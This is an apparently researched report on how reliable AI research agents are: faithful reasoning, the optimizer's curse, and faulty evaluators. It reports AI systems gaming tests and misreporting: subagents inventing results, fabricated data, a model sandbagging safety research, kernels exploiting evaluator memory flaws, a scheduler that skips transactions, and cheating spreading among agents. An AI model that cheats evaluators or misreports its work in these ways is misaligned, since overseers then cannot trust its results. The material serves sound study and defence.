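*Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a program that automates more of the checking. The program first reads the code, which can reveal, for example, that a paper names a real dataset while the code generates artificial data. It then runs the code and compares the output with the paper's results.

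In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found much more accurate reporting. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both. But Kirgis and colleagues checked the raw model calls and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped claims that failed further tests and supplied code to reproduce every result. In five cases, a subagent to which the main agent had delegated work invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents, caught all five.

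Such checks may explain part of the difference from earlier systems. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes one agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks but had no verified results. The problem went away only when the system around the agent rejected unchecked claims.

The papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied also show that accurate reporting does not guarantee a sound conclusion. One agent looked for a signal inside a model that would reveal when the model's input data had changed in character. It tried a few signals, none of which worked, and argued that no such signal could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The experiments were real and the numbers were right, but they did not support the agent's claim.

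The other agent planned to evaluate three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, disregarded the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Anyone who later reads only the plan will think the chosen method outperformed the other two. A plan records what an agent intended, so it belongs in the record of the agent's choices only if the logs show that the agent carried it out.

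### How agents use evidence

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined how agents get from results to conclusions in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure. In others, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution, it had to form hypotheses and design experiments to choose between them.

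They turned a sample of the written traces into graphs. A language model labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and drew arrows between steps that depended on one another. It had to quote a supporting passage for each label and arrow. If an agent guesses that a solution contains silver, adds chloride, sees no solid form and drops the guess, the graph runs from the hypothesis through the test and the evidence to an update. If the agent sees no solid but carries on as though silver were present, no arrow leads from the evidence to another step.

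| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered a result and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because a result contradicted it | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

Each figure is the share of traces that contain the pattern at least once, so the first row doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. Some of the patterns can be harmless. Unused results were most common in the procedural tasks (82% of traces), where the output of a routine step may need no comment. Similarly, an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Untested hypotheses are harder to excuse, and they were more common in the tasks that depended on hypotheses (63% of traces).

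Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces and was also one of the three models tested. On 25 traces, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. This suggests the labels are reliable, though the sample is small.

The age of the models is a bigger problem for anyone applying these rates in late 2026. The other two were GPT-4o, in a version from August 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025. The agents in Prime Intellect's August 2026 speedrun repeated borderline tests and removed components that had stopped helping, behaviour that was rare in this study. But Ríos-García and colleagues found that the stronger of their three models wrote down more hypotheses and evidence but connected them in much the same way. The rates are probably out of date, and nobody can say by how much until someone repeats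 the analysis with current models.

They also argue that better scaffolding won't fix the problem. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But they compared only two fairly similar scaffolds. The agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) had to enter each hypothesis in a registry, along with its tests and any changes in the agent's belief, and it followed a hypothesis with a test 85% of the time. A rule like this clearly changes the record, but it is less clear whether it makes the tests harder to pass. The paper acknowledges that the agent may have been less rigorous in testing the hypotheses it considered most likely.

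All of these graphs describe text. An agent could use a result without mentioning it, or mention a result that had no effect on what it did next.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can also follow its evidence to a correct result and then explain the result wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and looked for it using a simulated particle detector buried in ice. The agents had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of the photons each particle produces. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. This share is higher for muons because part of a muon's straight track sends its light directly at the detector.

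Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, with prompts ranging from the bare question to the full formula. In four attempts, the agent got a result that held up on its data but defended it with an explanation that the data contradicted. The same happened in three of eight attempts by two Gemini 2.5 models. The conference abstract of *Position* gives four of eight, probably because it includes an attempt whose result also did not hold up. The full paper classes that attempt as an ordinary failure.

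Three of the four Opus cases involve the same mistake. Each agent measured the share of photons that arrived in roughly the first quarter of an event. With the detector 10 metres away, this share separated the particles excellently, at 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents explained the difference by saying that electrons produce a compact burst of light and so have a sharper leading edge. But when Eulig counted the photons in the first nanosecond of the same events, muons had the sharper edge, at 37% against 17% for electrons.

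The real reason was that electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. Suppose most of an event's photons arrive within 20 nanoseconds. If one photon arrives at 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains nearly all the photons. Without that late photon, the first quarter lasts 5 nanoseconds and contains far fewer. The agents had measured how far late photons stretched each event. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the difference disappeared and both shares were 51%. Someone who knew the real mechanism could have predicted this, but the agents' explanation gives no reason to expect it.

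An agent's explanation can be correct without guiding its design choices. Two other agents correctly reported that muons produce a tail of late photons and electrons do not. This implies that a very short time window should work best, but neither agent used one.

In another test, Eulig gave five agents a background note containing a false claim. All five rejected the claim because their data contradicted it. One of them then defended its own choice of measure by stating that muon photons spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres. So a reader can't assume that an agent that is honest about one piece of evidence will be careful with the next.

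The study covers a single task, and Eulig alone decided which attempts counted, so it shows that the problem exists in capable models but not how common it is. It does weaken one reason for trusting an agent's explanations, which is that the agent has seen all the data.

### Whether the stated reason influenced the choice

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. The usual test changes something that ought to be irrelevant and looks for an admission. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and notes the answer, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

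faithfulness = switches where the reasoning admits relying on the hint / all switches to the hinted answer.

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning reports this for 50 of them, the score is 25%. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of this test in which the hint always points to a wrong answer and the researchers use only questions that the model gets right without it. This makes it unlikely that the model changed its answer for another reason. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

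In 2025, Anthropic applied the hint test to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later scores are often higher, but they depend heavily on how the transcripts are graded. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and reports an overall score of 69.7% with one grading method and 82.6% with another.

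The most up-to-date comparison is *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on work at Redwood Research, which covers thirty models. Anthropic had stated that its recent models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to be useful, but all thirty still followed some. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely admitted it. Part of this silence may come from the way companies publish reasoning, since the newest closed models show users only a summary. The post's results also changed with the grader, and Claude 3 Opus found much less faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts. (An automated research system ran the experiments for this post, and the person supervising it had to correct several of its mistakes.)

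These scores may not carry over to research. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may have little effect on its answer. According to the review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent that works for days depends on its notes and plans, so they may be more faithful than reasoning written for a multiple-choice question.

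Researchers still disagree about how much a model's written reasoning contributes to its answers, even on hard problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares the text to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words barely matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model "is reasoning like a human would" and considers some earlier negative results obsolete. If Kambhampati is right, a trace can help a model reach a good design without containing the reasons for it.

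Research agents also differ from chatbots in that they get most of their information from files, logs and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models hints about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. Some hints appeared in the user's message and others in a tool's output. Some stated the preference directly, while others were material, such as a set of emails, from which the model had to infer it.

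They then calculated how often the answer followed the preference without any admission in the reasoning. This is F × (1 − A), where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and A is the share of those answers with an admission in the reasoning. For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those include an admission, 20% of all answers follow it without one. If only 30% include an admission, the figure rises to 35%.

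All 15 models mentioned the influence less often when it came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. They left it out 3 to 21 percentage points more often for tool outputs than for user messages. Telling the models to attribute everything to its source narrowed this gap for seven of them and widened it for four. The questions were about opinions, not designs, but an agent that picks an optimiser after seeing it in a retrieved file is in a similar position. Its notes may give a technical reason without mentioning the file.

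There is better news from a test that does not try to mislead the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other models then predicted the decision in a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The score is

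(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If predictors are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the explanation has removed 7 of the 25 points of error, or 28%. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to about 37%. The models' own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria that an outsider lacks.

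Even so, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated principle was to avoid taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

The two kinds of test are compatible because an explanation can include the main considerations, which helps with prediction, and still omit an influence such as a planted hint. Engineers who inherit a design may care about this kind of omission. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

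### Testing a stated reason

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, treat every explanation of a model's behaviour as a hypothesis and test it by changing the prompt. In one case, a Gemma model kept making the same coding error, and two misleading parameter names were the proposed cause. If that was right, renaming the parameters should make the error less frequent, so a program ran the edited prompt 30 times and counted the errors. Tools that read the model's internal activity were no substitute for such experiments. Another model predicted the effect of an edit just as well from the transcript alone as with any of three such tools.

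Training may make models better at explaining themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both models then became better at judging whether removing a hint would change their answer, although the training had included no hints.

The same approach works for design choices. In the Centaur log described by Ferreira and colleagues, the language model switched every layer to short-range attention and cited memory savings as a reason. Each part of the rationale needs a different test.

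| Part of the rationale | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Record of choice | The model made the change to save memory | Rerun the saved prompt many times, with and without a statement that memory is plentiful |
| Comparative evidence | Short-range attention improves the score | Change only the attention and train both versions with several seeds |
| Mechanism | It improves the score because it saves memory | Repeat the comparison on a GPU with much more memory, where the advantage should shrink |

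The agent's text is often the only evidence of options that it considered but never ran, and a reader can accept it as a list of candidates. The text is weaker evidence of why the agent picked one of them. If the statement about memory makes the model much less likely to choose short-range attention, memory was a real cause. If the statement has no clear effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have had a second reason that was enough by itself, as in the imaginary network where either component was enough. The test requires the saved prompt and the same version of the model.

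When the evidence is a comparison, the agent's text is useful mainly for finding the runs being compared. Once a reader has traced both numbers to the right experiments, the comparison counts as evidence regardless of the agent's motives. Anyone can run the other two tests in the table, even after the provider has withdrawn the model, because they need only the code.

An agent's stated mechanism is only a hypothesis until it predicts something new. Eulig proposes turning the agent's explanation into a prediction about which of two values will be larger, under a condition that the agent did not use to support its claim, and then testing the prediction with a simulation or experiment. This check exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. Eulig found the other three by calculating the correct measure on the same data, which requires already knowing what that measure is. Eulig devised both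 checks after classifying the attempts, so they may work less well on new cases.

How much a successful prediction counts depends on how easily it could have come true anyway. Suppose a reader gives an agent's explanation a 40% chance of being right. It predicts that the new design will beat the old one on another dataset, which would happen 90% of the time if the explanation is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. If the prediction comes true, the chance that the explanation is right becomes

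0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

If the prediction fails, the chance that the explanation is right drops to about 12%. A prediction about direction alone is therefore much better at exposing a wrong explanation than at confirming a right one. Suppose instead that the explanation predicts a gain of 1 to 1.5 points, which would happen 80% of the time if it is right but only 10% of the time if it is wrong. A success then raises the chance from 40% to 84%. Someone other than the agent should choose the test condition, since the agent could pick one where almost any explanation would succeed.

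## When does a good score come from luck or a faulty test?

Explaining why a design works assumes that it does. Often the only evidence is a high score, and a search that tries many designs tends to pick those with misleading scores. Some were lucky on the test, and others exploit a mistake in it. An engineer can then end up trying to explain good performance that the design doesn't have. Testing on new data exposes luck, but it often misses a faulty test, since a design that exploits the fault once will usually do so again.

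### The best of 50 equal designs

Suppose a program produces 50 designs, each of which would answer 40% of questions correctly in the long run. It tests each design on 100 questions and keeps the best. The standard error, which is the typical error due to the choice of questions, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 50 scores lies about 2.25 standard errors above the true value on average. The winner therefore appears to score 40 + 2.25 × 4.9, or about 51%.

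An ordinary significance test would make this result look convincing, because a single design with a true accuracy of 40% has less than a 2% chance of scoring 51% or higher. But among 50 such designs, the chance that at least one scores that high is 57%.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. Even when each estimate is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average, because an overestimate is more likely to come out highest. In their example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, the highest-rated of just three equally good options appears 0.85 standard deviations better than it is.

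A retest on 100 fresh questions can expose the problem. The winner should score about 40%, because nobody chose it for its answers to those questions, though its score could easily fall anywhere from 30% to 50%. With 1,000 fresh questions, that range would narrow to about 37% to 43%. But if the program rejects the winner, retests the runner-up and continues until some design does well, it is using the fresh questions to select a design too.

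Real designs usually differ somewhat in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the rest with Bayesian methods. In the simplest case, the expected genuine share of the winner's lead over the average design is

s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and e the standard error of the test. If the true accuracies vary by 3 points around 40%, the share is 9 / (9 + 24), or about 27%. The best of 50 would appear to score about 53%, but its true accuracy would be about 43.5%. There is something to explain in this design, but much less than its score suggests.

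### Luck in self-improving loops

Many language-model systems repeatedly change a prompt or program and keep each change that raises the score. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much luck adds to the score in this process. Small Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions at each step, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 questions that the loop had never used.

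The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

The logs of such a loop are weak evidence about which version is better. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were better than the ones they would replace. A change that lowers accuracy by one standard error of the comparison still has a 16% chance of scoring higher than the current version. If it does, the log will show an improvement, and any later explanation of why the change helped will be wrong because it didn't help.

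Scores on larger tests depend less on luck. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude-based research agents developed models for eight tasks. Most of the tasks had at least 5,000 examples in their validation sets, the data used to compare designs. Another agent summarised the winning approach in a very short prompt. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from this prompt and the training data, without the original code or the validation set. If the original score depended on accidents of the validation set, the prompt should be too short to convey them.

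Prompts of 32 tokens largely reproduced the original performance. One language model had about 30 non-default settings, but a 16-token prompt was enough to rebuild a model that did equally well. The settings missing from the prompt either mattered little or were ones a competent agent would choose anyway, so this check also indicates where a rationale is worth looking for. Bertran and colleagues then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. The resulting gains in validation score disappeared in the reproductions. The check caught every overfitted result and wrongly flagged 9% of those that were not overfitted.

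### The scheduler that skipped 99 transactions

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied both luck and a faulty test in code evolution. They compared three strategies on five tasks, running 40 seeds of 200 iterations for each combination. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the programs. Studies of these systems usually run one seed and rarely more than three, so Oved and colleagues used their logs to calculate the expected best score for any smaller number of seeds. The table shows the expected best score with one seed and with 40, where higher is better.

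| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving language models | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 |
| Sending data between clouds (thousandths) | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 |
| Scheduling transactions | 4,255 → 4,386 | 4,229 → 4,973 | 4,766 → 21,277 |
| Packing circles in a square | 2.614 → 2.636 | 2.547 → 2.623 | 2.614 → 2.636 |
| Spacing points in a triangle (hundredths) | 2.955 → 3.523 | 2.931 → 3.388 | 3.039 → 3.498 |

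On the cloud task, EvoX ranked last with one seed and first with 40. The best way to divide a budget between seeds and iterations also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on the language-model task, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each.

This is a different kind of luck from the one in the 50 designs. The evaluators for the first two tasks always give the same program the same score, so the best program is as good as it looks on that test. But one lucky seed can distort the credit given to the strategy, as it did in neural architecture search.

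The score of 21,277 came from a faulty test. The transaction task asks for a program that puts database transactions in an order that lets them all finish quickly. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + total time), and AdaEvolve's best program had a total time of 46, which gave it about four times the best earlier score. The program scheduled only one transaction from each workload of 100. The evaluator checked that the schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 100.

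OpenEvolve's best program was less blatant and dropped about 45 transactions from one of the three workloads. Only EvoX's best program completed all 300 transactions. It came last in the comparison with 40 seeds, so the ranking on this task partly reflects how much work each program skipped.

AdaEvolve found the one-transaction trick in two of its 40 seeds. A study with three seeds would have had about a 15% chance of including at least one of those two. The two seeds probably also explain why AdaEvolve leads the other strategies when each gets a single seed. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, lower than the average for either of the other strategies.

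Neither fresh workloads nor an ablation would have exposed the trick, because both rely on the same evaluator to produce the scores. On fresh workloads, the program would skip 99 transactions again and get a similar score. In an ablation, restoring the missing transactions would lower the score, so the table would list skipping them as the most valuable part of the design.

### Sakana's GPU kernels

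A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented a code-evolution system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that writes faster kernels. The system matched or beat the standard version on 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a public test set, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186 tasks. A few kernels seemed to run at least 50 times as fast. The company also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

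Outside researchers could not confirm the speedups. Within days of the paper's release, Sakana admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code and, in some cases, avoided the check for correct output. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the statement in which Sakana apologized and promised to revise the paper.

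A kernel can pass a correctness test without computing anything. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one case in which the evaluator runs the correct reference version and then reads the new kernel's output from the same area of memory. If the new kernel does nothing, the reference's answer is still there, so the output looks correct and the kernel looks extremely fast.

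Some test inputs were also too easy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of an operation that subtracts 2 from a number and replaces any negative result with zero. If every test input is between 0 and 1, the answer is always zero. A kernel that returns zero without reading its input then passes every test, although it would be wrong for an input of 3.

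*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reports results for a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times on all 200, but 1.49 times after the researchers excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some false speedups were as high as 120 times. The new test also used a variety of inputs. On two simple operations, the kernels became slower relative to the standard version when the input had a different shape from the one used in the search.

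### Hidden data changes and selective reporting

Research agents that write papers can also mislead readers by leaving things out. In a December 2025 talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) presented a study of two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and said that they peek at test data during training. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), the paper behind the talk, found other problems but reported that neither system did this.

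Luo and colleagues invented a task in which a hidden rule sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two groups. To look for leaks, they reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a system that learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%. Four of the 20 papers by The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. The system had replaced the supplied data with smaller samples or data it had made up, and the papers sometimes didn't mention this.

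A second experiment tested how the systems decide which result to report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments, in which the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. They then reversed the order of the test scores, changing nothing else. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores. Afterward, when that experiment had the best test score, the system picked it 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

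An automated research system can report a misleading test score even if it never trains on test examples. If it uses test scores to choose among experiments, the winning score tends to overstate how good the chosen design is, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may behave differently, but the problem comes partly from the scaffold, which supplies the test scores when the model is choosing. Developers can fix this by withholding the scores until the choice is final.

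### Asking where the gain came from

A leaderboard contains only scores, so the scheduler that skips transactions takes first place. An engineer who wants to know why it scored well has to ask how it saved so much time. A program that had found a better order should still take longer when the workload doubles, but one that schedules a single transaction whatever the workload would take about as long as before, and the engineer would notice that something was wrong.

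The same question separates real speedups from false ones. If an operation has to read 3 gigabytes of data on a GPU that can read 3 terabytes per second, it needs at least a millisecond. A kernel that appears to finish in a twentieth of a millisecond can't have read all its input. But some very large speedups have a good explanation. One of Sakana's kernels multiplied by a diagonal matrix, in which every entry off the diagonal is zero, and ran about 57 times as fast as the standard version. Multiplying by such a matrix only rescales the rows of the other matrix, so a program can skip nearly all the arithmetic of a full multiplication. A speedup of this size is plausible, though it would mostly reflect unnecessary arithmetic in the standard version.

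Researchers and agents can write an explanation for a design after seeing its score, even if the design was just the luckiest of 50 equally good ones. The explanation therefore still has to predict something new, such as how long a larger workload will take.

Other checks take less work because they don't require anyone to understand the design. Before a search starts, a researcher can submit a program that does nothing or returns a constant, and see whether the evaluator accepts it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automate this kind of check by having one agent attack a test and another repair it. They found that current models given only the task description could cheat on 323 (16%) of 1,968 tasks in five agent benchmarks. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants flaws in tasks so that software can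 detect when an agent exploits one. The method measures how often a model cheats, but it doesn't reveal flaws that were already there.

Reading the logs helps too. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to decide whether a project had one of four faults, in samples where half of the projects had one. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The task is still hard for newer models. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test Meta built from 169 agent logs with an average of 264 commands each, of which typically only one was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms.

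### What changes with thousands of candidates

Human researchers make the same mistakes. In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) describe "grad student descent", in which students try one change after another until the score improves and then invent a reason for it. They also criticise researchers for reusing test sets and leaving out negative results. As evidence, they cite a study in which the accuracy of existing networks fell by 4% to 15% on a new CIFAR-10 test set. But later work suggested that the new images were slightly harder, and Bertran and colleagues cite studies in which most improvements on old benchmarks carried over to new data, despite the reuse of tests.

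Trying more designs increases how much luck inflates the best score, but only slowly. The table gives the expected best score when every design has a true accuracy of 40%.

| Designs tried | 100 test questions | 1,000 test questions | 10,000 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 43.5% | 41.1% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 45.0% | 41.6% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 46.0% | 41.9% |

Going from 50 designs to 10,000 adds about 8 points on the small test and less than 1 point on the largest. A laboratory that can evaluate thousands of designs can often also use a larger test, or at least a fresh one for the winner.

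Faulty tests are a bigger concern than luck. Suppose one candidate in 5,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator. Somebody who tries 20 designs has a 0.4% chance of finding one, while a search with 8,000 candidates has an 80% chance. The exploit may score far above any design that doesn't use the flaw, in which case the search will select it. A larger test set doesn't help if every question has the same flaw. A person who wrote a program that skips 99 of 100 transactions would know what they had done, but an automated search can return such a program without anyone having read it.

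Candidates in these searches also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the shared record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Code-evolution systems often put high-scoring programs into the prompt for the next candidate, so one successful exploit can quickly lead to many more.

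Better models may reduce the problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But if models cheat a tenth as often and a search tries ten times as many candidates, it will find about as many exploits as before.

Oved and colleagues see an advantage in large searches because 40 seeds exposed a flaw that one or three would probably have missed. That advantage holds if somebody reads the winning program. Automated searches can also keep a complete count of the designs they tried, which human researchers seldom do.

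## Does it matter if nobody can justify a design that works?

There are good arguments for using a design even when nobody can say why its parts are there, provided it does well on fresh data and its evaluator has no known flaw. Human researchers have worked this way for years, and a design that passes enough tests arguably doesn't need an explanation. These arguments are weaker as a case for doing without comparative evidence, and they don't help an engineer who has to use the design under new conditions.

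### Human researchers already build this way

Most open language models contain a component whose inventor declined to explain it. These models are transformers, which alternate between attention and a feed-forward part. The original feed-forward part multiplies its input x by a matrix W, replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies the result by another matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, added a gate. The input also passes through a third matrix, V, and the layer multiplies the two results together, number by number. One version, SwiGLU, computes

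SwiGLU(x) = Swish(xW) × (xV),

where Swish(z) is z multiplied by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer made the gated layers narrower, so that every version had the same number of parameters and needed the same amount of computation. The table gives the log-perplexity on held-out text after full training, where lower is better.

| Function applied to xW | Without a gate | With a gate |
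|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU (a smoother ReLU) | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| None | not tested | 1.648 |

The gate helps with all three functions, and the choice of function makes little difference. Shazeer also repeated shorter runs to measure noise, and in those SwiGLU led ReLU by 0.053, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.005. These comparisons are good evidence that the gate helps, but they don't show why. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the results to "divine benevolence".

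The result held up in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), which compared many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared setting. SwiGLU was among the few that improved initial training, later fine-tuning and translation without slowing the model down. The test was not fully independent, because Shazeer was one of the researchers and the setting resembled the original one, but later developers adopted SwiGLU widely.

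Batch normalisation came with an explanation that was probably wrong. The technique rescales the values entering a layer to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over each batch of training examples. Its inventors, Ioffe and Szegedy, argued that it helps training by reducing how much each layer's inputs shift as the earlier layers change. By 2018 most deep learning models used it by default.

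In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation by adding random noise after the normalisation, with a mean and spread that changed at every step. This made the layers' inputs shift more than in a network without normalisation, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as one with normalisation and no added noise. The researchers also found that normalisation often increased how much each layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers were updated.

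"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposed that normalisation smooths the loss, so the gradient stays a reliable guide over longer steps and training can use a higher learning rate. Other ways of rescaling each layer's inputs smoothed the loss similarly and worked about as well, even though they made the inputs shift more. Engineers who had believed the original explanation, that normalisation helps by reducing this shift, lost little by it because normalisation did help.

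### Designs that did not carry over

SwiGLU and batch normalisation are famous because they worked, but Narang and colleagues found that most of the modifications they tested brought no meaningful improvement. Many of those that did help were small changes or came from people who used the same code. To rule out mistakes in their own versions, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check them, and all six who replied confirmed they were correct. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an evolutionary search, was among the architectures that generally did poorly.

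Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on 12 tests. Six modifications were better than the baseline by more than twice the standard deviation between seeds, six were worse by that margin, and seven differed by less. Only two of the six better ones still counted as improvements after a strict correction for making 19 comparisons. Every model used the same training settings, so some modifications might do better with settings chosen for them.

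Unequal tuning has also inflated claims about optimisers. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested ten alternatives to AdamW, many of which had been claimed to train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. They tuned every optimiser separately and counted the tokens each needed to reach a given loss. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times. Much of the claimed gain came from comparison with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model.

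Lion, one of the ten, adjusts each weight separately. After tuning, the optimisers that do this were all about as fast as AdamW. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with 0.1, so comparing them at the same value would have been unfair to one of them. The mathematical analysis of Lion explains what its rule does, but Lion may have little advantage over AdamW on language models.

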